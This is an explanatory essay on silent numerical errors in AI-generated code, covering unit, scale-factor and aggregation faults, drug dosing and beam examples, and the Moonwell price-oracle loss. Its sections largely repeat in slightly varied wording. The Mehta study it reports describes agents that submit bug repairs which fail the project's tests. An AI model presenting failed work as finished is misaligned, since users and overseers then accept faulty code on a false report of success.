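# Silent quantitative errors in AI-generated code for finance, medicine and engineering

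## What a silent quantitative error is

A silent quantitative error is a fault that makes a program return a believable but wrong number without crashing or giving a warning. The fault may be as small as using a weight in pounds where a formula needs kilograms, and the wrong number may be a drug dose, a bond price or the load on a beam. Human programmers have always made such errors, but the subject has become more pressing because large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of the programs, spreadsheet formulas, database queries and simulation input files that produce these numbers. The term "AI-generated code" covers all of these, whether a model wrote the whole file or only part of it.

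### From a request to a program that runs

A language model produces code the same way it produces any other text. Software first splits the request, say for code that estimates kidney function from age, weight and a blood test, into short pieces called tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the computation repeats on the longer text. Every piece of code influences the pieces after it, so one early mistake can shape the rest, as Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* They therefore classified each faulty program by its first error.

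This process produces instructions for calculating kidney function. A computer calculates the value later by running them on a patient's data. If the request didn't specify a unit for weight, the code still fixes one, because a formula that uses weight must be written for kilograms or some other unit.

An agent is a language model that can also run the code it writes, read the results, including any error messages, and revise the code over many steps. This loop is good at removing faults that produce error messages. When a fault produces no message, the agent gets no sign of it unless it writes its own test, and that test may be based on the same misreading as the code (a shared error).

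A successful run shows only that the code is well formed and that the computer could execute it. Before execution, a parser checks the code's grammar. In languages such as Java and Rust, a compiler then checks types, meaning the category each value belongs to, so that no instruction multiplies a date by a surname. During execution, the computer halts at any step it cannot carry out, such as a division by zero. None of these checks compares the result with what the user wanted.

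Failures at these stages are reported when they happen, usually with the line of code involved. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) collected 86,726 such failures from seven models writing in four languages. In 52,669 cases the code did not compile, and in the other 34,057 it compiled but hit an error while running. The study left out programs that ran but gave wrong output, because judging those takes reasoning about what the program should have done. That was sensible for the study's purpose, but it means the collection contains no silent errors.

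Silent errors, in which a program runs but gives the wrong answer, were the most common type of failure for every model Dou and colleagues tested. On the hardest of their three problem sets, 1.2% of GPT-4's programs had syntax errors, 7.2% had runtime errors and 39.3% behaved incorrectly. Those models are now outdated, but one example from the study is still instructive. The task was to merge a list of whole numbers into one, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 123. The generated code multiplied the running result by ten and added the next number. This works for 1, 2, 3, but for 4 and 56 it returns 96 instead of 456. The researchers found the fault because the problem came with known answers to test against.

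Preventing failures that raise an error does not necessarily prevent silent ones. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the real table and column names of an Oracle database before it writes a query. Failures from invented or mistaken names fell from an estimated 469 to at most 6. Another 174 queries ran without raising an error but returned a result that did not match the reference answer.

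Rounding error is a different problem, and the rest of the discussion leaves it aside. Computers store most fractions approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 typically comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The error is usually negligible, although it can grow in long calculations or at low precision. *Ekka* (2026), a study of silent faults in the software that runs language models, attributes about 19.4% of the issues it examined to numerical precision alone, with no logical defect. More digits or a different order of operations can fix a rounding error, but they can't correct a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

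### Unit errors

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as mass, force or money. A unit is a measure of that quantity, such as kilograms or pounds for mass, newtons or pounds-force for force, and dollars or euros for money. A unit error occurs when code uses a number in one unit as if it were in another. *Text2Model* (2025), on AI-written models of chemical reactors, lists, as one type of error, an equation that mixes joules with calories. Both measure energy, so the dimensions agree, but the result is off by the conversion factor between them. A check that compares only dimensions will catch code that adds a mass to a force, but not code that adds pounds to kilograms.

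Medicine has a good example in the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. The equation dates from 1976 and rests on data from 249 men, and the National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* advises clinicians to move to newer ones. It has not gone away, however. As Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026), in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, explain, drug labels still set dose limits by it, so prescribers and their software still need it. For men it reads:

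clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

Suppose a 70-year-old man weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL. The numerator is 70 × 70 = 4,900, the denominator is 72 × 1.2 = 86.4, and his clearance is 56.7 mL/min. If the hospital's records hold his weight in pounds, as 154, and the code puts this number into the formula without converting it, the numerator becomes 70 × 154 = 10,780 and the clearance comes out at 124.8 mL/min.

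That result looks healthy. MedlinePlus, a US government site for patients, gives the normal range for men as 97 to 137 mL/min and says the level falls with age. A kidney specialist might question a result of 124.8 in a man of 70, but a program that checks the result against this range would accept it.

The consequences depend on how the number is used. Gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, leaves the body through the kidneys, so the US drug regulator, the FDA, tells prescribers on the label to adjust the dose when kidney function is reduced. The dosing table in the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Renal Impairment* allows 400 to 1,400 mg a day at a clearance of 30 to 59 mL/min, and 900 to 3,600 mg at 60 or above. The error moves the man from the lower band to the upper one, where the maximum dose is more than two and a half times as high.

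Ordinary data types do not prevent this error. Most programming languages store the weight as a floating-point number, the usual type for values with decimals, and both 70.0 and 154.0 are valid. The type excludes the word "seventy" but does not record that the weight should be in kilograms. That information is in a column heading or a manual, or only in the memory of whoever set up the form. Programmers can attach units to numbers with special libraries, but most everyday code does not use them.

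The units in this formula also do not cancel. Years times kilograms, divided by milligrams per decilitre, does not reduce to millilitres per minute. The constant 72 absorbs the difference, so the equation holds only for the units it was fitted to. A programmer has to know those units already, because the formula does not show them without its labels.

### Scale-factor errors

A scale-factor error makes a result wrong by a fixed multiple, such as 10, 100 or 1,000, or by a missing conversion rate. Code that reads an interest rate of 5% as 5 instead of 0.05 charges a hundred times the interest. Scale-factor errors are defined by the pattern in the result, and they overlap with unit errors, which are defined by their cause. Confusing units is one common way to lose a factor. The clearance above, for example, is too high by a factor of 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram.

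Engineering supplies a case where the formula itself is beyond reproach. A cantilever is a beam with one end fixed and the other free, like the beam under a balcony. A load at the free end bends it down by

deflection = PL³ / (3EI)

where P is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Let L be 2 m, E be 210 GPa (steel) and I be 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴. The denominator is then 3 × 210 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 5.04 million. The load is 1,000 pounds-force, which equals 4,448 newtons, and the tip moves by 4,448 × 8 / 5,040,000 m, or 7.06 mm. Code that takes the 1,000 for newtons returns 1.59 mm.

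Unlike Cockcroft–Gault, this equation works in any consistent set of units. A reviewer who compares the code with a textbook will find the formula correct, and the arithmetic is also correct. The only error is a missing multiplication by 4.448 before the calculation starts. If the designer can tolerate 5 mm of movement, the beam passes comfortably on the false figure even though the true figure exceeds the limit.

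Code can also leave out a necessary factor even when its units are consistent. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three small models write 450 scripts for safety calculations on building sites. One task was to check whether some scaffold planks would hold two people. US rules require a scaffold to support at least four times the intended load, so two workers of 180 lb each need planks that can bear 1,440 lb. The script compared the workers' combined 360 lb with a plank strength of 500 lb and reported that the planks were safe. All the values were in pounds, but the script left out the safety factor of four, which comes from a regulation and not from the physics of the plank.

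### Aggregation errors

An aggregation error is a sum, average or count that uses the wrong rows, groups or period, or that counts rows twice. The most common textbook case comes from a join, the database operation that combines two tables by matching a value they share.

Suppose a lender has two loans, one of 100 and one of 200. A second table lists payments, with three rows for the first loan and one for the second. An analyst wants the total lent alongside some detail about payments, and the AI-generated query joins the tables on the loan number. The result has one row for every matching pair:

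| Loan | Amount lent | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | first |
| A | 100 | second |
| A | 100 | third |
| B | 200 | first |

The "amount lent" column adds up to 500, but the lender has lent only 300. The average comes out as 125 instead of 150, so the same join overstates the total and understates the average.

Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* gives a slightly larger example, in which joining three orders to a table of the items ordered makes their total value appear to be $223.44 instead of $124.84. The number of items, which comes from the same joined table, is still correct, so the join itself cannot be called a mistake.

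Database types help as little with this double count as they do with pounds. A column has a name and a type, and the amounts in the table above are valid numbers. The joined table does not record whether one row stands for a loan, a payment, or a loan paired with a payment. The designer of a stored table can declare which column identifies a row, but the sum function adds up whatever rows it receives. Looker, the Google analysis tool that the page describes, avoids the double count only if an analyst has first declared the identifying column and how the tables relate.

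An aggregation error is harder to recognise than a missing factor of 1,000 because its size depends on the data. While each of the two loans has only one payment, the faulty query returns the correct total of 300. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in database queries, counts such a query as wrong even when it gives the right number on the current data. This seems the only workable rule, because otherwise the same query would be correct in January and wrong in February.

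Errors of this kind seem to be common in AI-written queries. Of the 174 silent failures in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, an estimated 60–70% came from a missing grouping or from totals at the wrong level of detail. The estimate is rough and comes from inspecting the outputs of one method on one type of database.

### Why a small factor is more dangerous than a large one

If the code in the kidney example had confused the units of creatinine, the error would have been easy to notice. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L. Putting 106 into the formula gives a clearance of 0.64 mL/min, which describes kidneys that have practically stopped working, so any clinician would check the result. A unit error in the cantilever example would be similarly obvious. If the code takes the length in feet and treats it as metres, the calculated sag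 is 35 times too large because the formula cubes the length, and a two-metre steel beam appears to sag by 25 cm.

The factor of 2.2 is harmful because the correct and incorrect values are both believable. A much smaller error could also have changed the man's gabapentin dose, since his true clearance of 56.7 is less than 6% below the dosing threshold of 60. Tiny errors far from any threshold do little harm, and enormous ones tend to get caught. The worst errors are large enough to change a decision but small enough that the result looks normal.

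LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested how people react to errors of this size by giving students an on-screen calculator that returned false answers to one subtraction and one division problem. When the answers were 15% too high, 21% of the students who used the calculator for the subtraction showed suspicion by rechecking or overriding the result, as did 7% of those who used it for the division. In a second experiment, the answers were 120% too high, or 2.2 times the true value, as when pounds are mistaken for kilograms. The figures rose to 61% for the subtraction and 15% for the division.

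When LaCour and colleagues pooled their experiments, larger errors were clearly easier to notice only when the problem had a concrete setting. For example, 114 looks odd as a grandmother's age but not as a bare number. The participants were undergraduates doing arithmetic, and a pharmacist with a patient in the room has much more context for judging a number. But AI-generated code often outputs its result as a bare number or passes it directly to another program.

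### Counting the errors that get through

Two quantities determine how many wrong numbers reach the people who rely on them. One is the rate at which the code is wrong. The other is the miss rate of the check, the share of wrong results that the check lets through. Their product is the rate of undetected errors:

rate of undetected errors = rate of wrong code × miss rate

If 10% of results are wrong and the check misses 30% of those, 3% of all results are wrong and undetected, or 300 in a batch of 10,000. Halving either rate halves that number if the other stays the same. But a better model could make fewer errors while leaving mainly those that are hard to see, which would raise the miss rate. Multiplying the miss rates of two successive checks to get a combined rate is also unreliable unless the checks tend to miss different errors.

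The formula can be applied to the most common check, which is whether the code runs. In Uddin's study, 66 of the 450 scripts failed to run, and 174 of the 384 that did run had faulty safety logic. Running the code therefore exposed 66 of the 240 bad scripts and missed the other 174, a miss rate of 72.5%. Those 174 scripts with silent errors were 38.7% of the total. I would not apply these percentages to current systems, because the models were small and old, and another AI model graded the scripts without being given any regulatory text.

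## What a silent quantitative error is

A silent quantitative error is a fault that makes a program return a believable but wrong number without crashing or giving a warning. The fault may be as small as using a weight in pounds where a formula needs kilograms, and the wrong number may be a drug dose, a bond price or the load on a beam. Human programmers have always made such errors, but the subject has become more pressing because large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of the programs, spreadsheet formulas, database queries and simulation input files that produce these numbers. The term AI-generated code covers all of these, whether a model wrote all or part of the file.

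### From a request to a program that runs

A language model writes code the same way it writes any other text. Software first splits the request, for example for code that estimates kidney function from age, weight and a blood test, into short pieces called tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* that the code already written therefore influences the code that follows, and one early mistake can affect the rest. For this reason, they classified each faulty program by its first error.

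This process produces a set of instructions. A computer later executes them on a patient's data to calculate kidney function. If the request didn't specify the unit of weight, the code still implies one, because a formula that includes weight has to treat it as kilograms or as some other unit.

An agent is a language model that can also run the code it writes, read the results and revise its work over many steps. This loop is good at removing faults that produce error messages. If a fault produces no message, the agent has no sign of it unless it writes a test, and that test may be based on the same misreading as the code (a shared error).

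Code can run to completion and still give a wrong result, because none of the automatic checks compare the result with what the user wanted. Before the code runs, a parser checks its grammar. In languages such as Java and Rust, a compiler then checks types, the categories that values belong to, so that the code cannot, for example, multiply a date by a name. While the code runs, the computer halts at any step it cannot carry out, such as a division by zero.

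Failures at these stages are loud, meaning that they produce an error message, which usually points to a line of code. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 such failures in code written by seven models in four languages. In 52,669 cases the code did not compile, and in 34,057 it compiled but hit an error while running. They left out programs that ran but gave wrong output, because judging those requires reasoning about what the program should have done. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means that this very large collection of errors in AI-generated code contains no silent ones.

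Silent errors, in which a program runs but gives the wrong answer, were the most common type of failure overall in the tests of Dou and colleagues. On the hardest of their three problem sets, GPT-4 made syntax errors in 1.2% of its programs, hit runtime errors in 7.2% and produced wrong behaviour in 39.3%. Those models have since been superseded, but one of the examples is still instructive. The task was to merge a list of whole numbers into one, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 123. The generated code multiplied the running result by ten and added the next number, which gives 123 correctly but turns 4 and 56 into 96 instead of 456. The researchers found the fault because the problem came with known answers to test against.

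Preventing visible failures does not necessarily prevent silent ones. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the actual structure of an Oracle database when it writes a query. Failures from invented or mistaken table and column names fell from an estimated 469 to at most 6, but another 174 queries ran without error and returned a result that did not match the reference answer.

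Rounding error is a different problem, which arises because computers store most fractions approximately. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 typically comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The error is usually negligible but can grow in long calculations or at low precision. *Ekka* (2026), a study of silent faults in the software that runs language models, attributes about 19.4% of the issues to numerical precision alone, with no logical defect. More digits or a different order of operations can fix a rounding error, but extra digits do not correct a weight given in the wrong unit.

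### Unit errors

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as mass, force or money. A unit is a measure for it, such as kilograms or pounds for mass, newtons or pounds-force for force, and dollars or euros for money. A unit error occurs when code uses a number in one unit as if it were in another. *Text2Model* (2025), on AI-written models of chemical reactors, lists an equation that mixes joules with calories as one type of error. Both units measure energy, so the dimensions agree, but the result is off by the conversion factor between them. A check that compares only dimensions will catch code that adds a mass to a force but will miss code that confuses pounds with kilograms.

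Medicine has a good example in the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. The equation dates from 1976 and rests on data from 249 men, and the National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* advises clinicians to move to newer ones. It has not gone away, however. As Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026), in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, explain, some drug labels still set dose limits by it, so prescribers and their software still need it. For men it reads:

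clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

Suppose a 70-year-old man weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL. The top of the fraction is (140 − 70) × 70 = 4,900, the bottom is 72 × 1.2 = 86.4, and his clearance is 56.7 mL/min. If the hospital's records hold his weight in pounds, as 154, and the code uses that number without converting it, the top becomes 70 × 154 = 10,780 and the clearance becomes 124.8 mL/min.

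A creatinine clearance of 124.8 mL/min looks healthy. MedlinePlus, a US government site for patients, gives the normal range for men as 97 to 137 mL/min and adds that the level falls with age. A kidney specialist might question such a high result in a 70-year-old man, but a program that compares it with the published range would accept it.

The consequences depend on how the number is used. Gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, leaves the body through the kidneys, and its FDA label calls for a dose adjustment in patients with reduced kidney function. The dosing table in the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Renal Impairment* allows 400 to 1,400 mg a day at a clearance of 30 to 59 mL/min, and 900 to 3,600 mg a day at 60 or above. The error moves the man from the lower band to the upper one, where the maximum dose is more than two and a half times as high.

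Ordinary data types don't prevent this kind of error. Most programming languages store the weight as a floating-point number, the usual type for values with decimals, and 70.0 and 154.0 are equally valid. The type excludes the word "seventy" but doesn't record that the weight should be in kilograms. That information is in a column heading or a manual, or only in the memory of whoever set up the form. Programmers can attach units to numbers with special libraries, but most everyday code doesn't use them.

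Another source of error in this formula is that years times kilograms, divided by milligrams per decilitre, does not reduce to millilitres per minute. The constant 72 makes up the difference, so the equation holds only for the units it was fitted to. A programmer has to know those units, because they cannot be worked out from the unlabelled formula.

### Scale-factor errors

A scale-factor error makes a result wrong by a fixed multiple, such as 10, 100 or 1,000, or by a missing conversion rate. For example, code that reads an interest rate of 5% as 5 instead of 0.05 charges 100 times the correct interest. Confusing units is a common cause, as in the clearance above, which is too high by a factor of 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram. Such an error belongs to both categories, because unit errors are named for their cause and scale-factor errors for the pattern in the result.

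Engineering supplies a case where the formula itself is beyond reproach. A cantilever is a beam with one end fixed and the other free, like the beam under a balcony. A load at the free end bends it down by

deflection = PL³ / (3EI)

where P is the load, L the length, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Let L be 2 m, E be 210 GPa (steel) and I be 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴. The denominator is then 3 × 210 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 5.04 million. The load is 1,000 pounds-force, which equals 4,448 newtons, and the tip moves by 4,448 × 8 / 5,040,000 m, or 7.06 mm. Code that takes the 1,000 for newtons returns 1.59 mm.

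Unlike Cockcroft–Gault, this equation works in any consistent set of units. A reviewer who compares the code with a textbook will find the formula correct, and the arithmetic is also correct. The only error is a missing multiplication by 4.448 before the calculation starts. If the designer can tolerate 5 mm of movement, the beam passes comfortably on the incorrect result, even though its true movement exceeds that limit.

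Code can also omit a necessary factor even when every unit is correct. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had three small models write 450 scripts for safety calculations on building sites. One script was supposed to check whether some scaffold planks would hold two people. US rules require a scaffold to support at least four times the intended load, so two workers of 180 lb each need planks that can bear 1,440 lb. The script compared the workers' combined 360 lb directly with a plank strength of 500 lb and reported that the planks were safe. All the values were in pounds, so checking the units would not have revealed the missing safety factor of four, which comes from a regulation.

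### Aggregation errors

An aggregation error is a sum, average or count that covers the wrong rows, groups or period, or includes rows twice. A typical cause is a join, which combines two database tables by matching a value they share.

Suppose a lender has two loans, one of 100 and one of 200. A second table lists payments, with three rows for the first loan and one for the second. An analyst wants the total lent alongside some detail about payments, and the AI-generated query joins the tables on the loan number. The result has one row for every matching pair:

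| Loan | Amount lent | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | first |
| A | 100 | second |
| A | 100 | third |
| B | 200 | first |

The "amount lent" column adds up to 500, but the lender has lent only 300. The same join also lowers the average, from 150 to 125.

Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* gives a slightly larger version, in which three orders worth $124.84 in total appear to be worth $223.44 after a join to a table of the items ordered. The joined table still gives the correct number of items, so the join itself is not a mistake.

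Database types help as little with this error as they do with pounds. A column has a name and a type, and the amounts in the table above are valid numbers. The joined table does not record whether one row stands for a loan, a payment, or a loan paired with a payment. The designer of a stored table can declare which column identifies a row, but the sum function adds up whatever rows it receives. Looker, the analysis tool that Google Cloud describes, avoids the double count only if an analyst has first declared the identifying column and how the tables relate.

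The size of an aggregation error depends on the data, which makes it harder to recognise than a missing factor of 1,000. While each of the two loans has only one payment, the faulty query returns the correct figure, 300. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in database queries, counts such a query as wrong even when it gives the right number on the current data. This seems the only workable rule, because otherwise a correct query could become wrong when new payments are added, with no change to its text.

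Errors of this kind seem to be common in AI-written queries. Of the 174 silent failures in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, an estimated 60–70% came from a missing grouping or from totals at the wrong level of detail. This rough figure comes from inspecting the outputs of one method on one type of database.

### Why a small factor is more dangerous than a large one

Confusing the units of creatinine in the kidney example would have produced a much more obvious error. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L. With 106 in the formula, the clearance falls to 0.64 mL/min, which would mean the kidneys had almost stopped working, so any clinician would check the result. The cantilever example also gives an implausible result if the code treats a length in feet as metres. The formula cubes the length, so the code overstates the deflection by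 a factor of 35, and a two-metre steel beam appears to sag by 25 cm.

The factor of 2.2 is harmful because it turns one believable value into another. The man's true clearance is 56.7 and the gabapentin dose changes at 60, so a result only 6% too high would also have put him in the wrong dose range. Tiny errors far from such a threshold do little harm, and people tend to catch enormous ones. The worst errors are large enough to change a decision but still produce a result that looks normal.

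In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested how people react to errors of this size. They gave students an on-screen calculator that returned false answers on two problems, a subtraction and a division. When the answers were 15% too high, 21% of the students who used the calculator for the subtraction rechecked or overrode the result, as did 7% of those who used it for the division. In a second experiment, the answers were 120% too high, the same factor of 2.2 as using pounds for kilograms, and the figures were 61% and 15%.

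When LaCour and colleagues pooled their experiments, larger errors were clearly easier to notice only in problems with a concrete setting. For example, 114 looks odd as a grandmother's age but not as a bare number. The participants were undergraduates doing arithmetic, and a pharmacist with a patient in the room has much more context for judging a result. But AI-generated code often delivers its result as a bare number or passes it straight to another program.

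### Counting the errors that get through

Two quantities determine how many wrong numbers reach the people who rely on them. One is the rate at which the code is wrong. The other is the miss rate of the check, the share of wrong results that the check lets through. Their product is the rate of undetected errors:

rate of undetected errors = rate of wrong code × miss rate

If 10% of results are wrong and the check misses 30% of those, 3% of all results are wrong and undetected, or 300 in a batch of 10,000. Halving either rate halves the number of undetected errors if the other rate stays the same. But it might not, because a better model could make fewer errors while leaving mainly those that are hard to see, which would raise the miss rate. The miss rates of two successive checks can be multiplied only if the checks tend to miss different errors.

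The formula can be applied to the most basic check, running the code. In Uddin's study, 66 of the 450 scripts failed to run, and 174 of the 384 that did run had faulty safety logic. Running the code therefore exposed only 66 of the 240 bad scripts, a miss rate of 72.5%. The 174 it missed, 38.7% of all the scripts, were wrong with no outward sign of it. These percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems, because the study tested small, old models and relied on another AI model to grade the scripts without giving it any regulatory text.

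When an agent submits its work, that is a second sign of apparent success. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had agents repair bugs in open-source Python projects, with five attempts at each of 50 tasks. GPT-5 submitted a repair on every attempt, and 44% of its attempts passed the project's tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a repair on 70% of attempts and passed on 50%. A user who trusted every submission would have accepted a faulty repair on 56% of attempts with GPT-5 and about 20% with Gemini. The two agents failed about equally often, and most of the difference in accepted faulty repairs comes from the attempts that Gemini ended without submitting anything. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the study tested bug repair rather than tasks such as dose calculation.

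Measuring either rate requires reference values, which are answers obtained independently of the code, for instance by hand calculation, from a worked example in a manual, or by measuring the real beam. For the three examples above, a pocket calculator is enough. In ordinary work, people ask for code because they do not have the answer, and finding it another way may take as much work. Mehta notes that teams running agents rarely have a trustworthy test for each repair, so they watch whether the agent finished. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for such a test. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five repairs that GPT-5 submitted failed, and the wrong repairs for a task resembled one another.

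Sometimes the data alone cannot determine a reference value. In one case, *TrustDABench* (2026), a set of data analysis tests, adds a second record for one product to a ledger of kitchen range hoods. Both records list the same model and barcodes, but the original gives a quantity of 43 and the new one gives 25. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the whole column and reported 1,176. The true total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record is valid, and only someone who knows the stock can tell which one is.

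Even when a script's output matches a reference value, that may be little evidence that the code is correct. Another of Uddin's scripts was meant to check whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. It compared an invented rail strength of 500 newtons with the weight of an invented 70 kg worker, about 687 newtons, and reported that the rail was too weak. This result was correct, because US rules require a rail to withstand 890 newtons. But the script didn't use that requirement, and it would have approved the same rail for a worker lighter than about 51 kg.

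## Incidents and field records of AI-written code

In February 2026, a price feed on the lending platform Moonwell valued an asset worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Exchanges publish the correct price, so a check would have taken seconds, but nobody compared the two before the code went live. An AI model had worked on the software change that introduced the error. The code and the resulting transactions are public, so outsiders could trace the error from the change to the money lost.

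### The missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell is part of decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain do work that a bank's staff would otherwise do. Its users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens against them. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay some of the debt in exchange for collateral at a discount. These liquidations protect lenders, and automated trading bots compete to carry them out. The prices that trigger liquidations come from an oracle, a program that brings outside data onto the blockchain.

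One of the tokens that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, from the exchange Coinbase. It represents ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, plus the rewards that this ether has earned, so in February one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. Getting from there to dollars takes a second rate:

dollars per cbETH = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH)

Multiplying the cbETH/ETH rate by the ETH/USD rate gives the price of cbETH in dollars. With ether at about $1,964, the price implied by the other figures, the result is 1.12 × 1,964, or about $2,200. According to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle used only the first rate. The lending programs then treated 1.12 ETH as $1.12, which was both a unit error and a scale-factor error.

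The faulty setting was part of a routine upgrade to price feeds from the supplier Chainlink. Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous author, gives the fullest account of how it went live. GitHub's AI assistant Copilot reviewed the four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and Moonwell's token holders voted 99.1% in favour. The upgrade took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, and bots began liquidating loans within the same block, the batch in which a blockchain records transactions. About four minutes later Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the price and cut the cbETH borrowing limit to 0.01.

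That limit stopped new loans but not liquidations. To correct the price, Moonwell needed a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and it could not skip them. Such delays give users time to inspect a change before it takes effect. The faulty upgrade presumably went through the same wait, and nobody caught the error then either.

The price was wrong by a factor of almost 2,000, but the bots acted on it before anyone at Anthias Labs saw it, and bot operators have no reason to make their bots reject a profitable price. A very large error is easy to notice, but that prevents harm only if someone checks the number before it is used.

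### Who lost what

At the false price, a bot could repay roughly $1 of debt and receive one cbETH. Bots seized 1,096.317 cbETH this way, worth $2.44 million according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026).

Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $11,000 against them. The oracle now valued the deposit at $11.20, so a bot could repay about $11 of the loan and take the whole deposit. The borrower would still owe $10,989, with no collateral. Borrowers in this position have little reason to repay, and the platform has no practical way to make them. DeFi platforms call such unpaid loans bad debt, and Moonwell's came to $1.78 million.

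Liquidations caused only part of the bad debt. Other users borrowed cbETH while it was undervalued. Five cbETH appeared to be worth $5.60, so a user could deposit $10, borrow tokens actually worth $11,000, and keep them. CoinDesk describes these borrowers as the smaller group, but they probably caused more than half of the bad debt, because 58% of it ($1.03 million) was in cbETH, according to Rekt's breakdown by token.

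A later recovery plan put the net losses of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million, an average of nearly $15,000 each. According to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base*, the plan offered them about $310,000 immediately and the rest from Moonwell's revenue within 12 months, subject to a vote. The total is higher than the other figures imply, since 1,096 cbETH at the plan's price of $2,200 is worth $2.41 million. Liquidations after the first count may explain the difference.

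The borrowers' $2.68 million in losses and the $1.78 million in bad debt also overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The plan calculated each borrower's loss as the value of the seized collateral minus only the debt that the bots had repaid. By that method, the borrower in the example lost $21,989, even though they still had the $11,000 they had borrowed. If they never repay it, half of that loss is the platform's.

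### The AI model's part in the error

The code's public history links this upgrade to AI, because its commits (saved sets of changes) list Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. According to the news site ForkLog, the security auditor Krum Pashov posted on 17 February that Claude "wrote vulnerable code". He asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" blockchain software, meaning code that people accept from a model without examining it closely.

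A co-author line applies to a whole commit and doesn't identify who wrote which part. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as a fix to the handling of signed numbers, a safeguard against deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import and a test that prices are greater than zero. The faulty price feed is not on the list. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but its evidence doesn't establish this. Claude may have written the faulty setting, or a person may have written it and Claude may have missed it. In either case, the new test could not catch the error, because the wrong price, 1.12, was greater than zero.

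Pashov soon qualified his charge by pointing out that a person reviews a model's code and decides what to do with it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* adds that he later accepted that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and that he faulted the project for testing too little. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy similarly told Protos' readers that an automated test of the whole system would catch such an error whoever wrote the code, and that Moonwell had no test of whether its prices were sensible.

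Ohtamaa also gave the change to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why it made the rate wrong. The question revealed that there was an error and roughly where it was, so even a correct answer would not show that Claude could have found it in an ordinary review.

Responsibility is therefore shared, and the model's portion is unclear. The sequence of approvals is better documented. Copilot, the human reviewers, the existing tests and the vote all let the same fault pass. These checks were hardly independent. Voters could reasonably assume that the reviewers had examined the code, and a test that only checks for positive numbers misses the same error as reviewers who never consider what the price should be. A number type that carried its unit, or a limit on sudden price changes, would have addressed the fault.

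### Pricing failures with no known link to AI

Moonwell and other DeFi platforms had lost money to bad prices before. The table compares the February error with four other incidents from the same period.

| Date and platform | What was wrong with the price | Reported loss | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Moonwell | Feeds priced three tokens below their price on exchanges | $1.7 million of bad debt | Not mentioned |
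| November 2025, Moonwell | A feed valued one wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ETH | $3.7 million of bad debt | Not mentioned |
| December 2025, Ribbon Finance | An upgrade mixed values with 8 and 18 decimal places | $2.7 million stolen | Not mentioned |
| February 2026, Moonwell | A feed left out the dollar price of ether | $1.78 million of bad debt | Claude named as co-author |
| August 2026, Moonwell | An attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token | Almost $9 million | Not mentioned |

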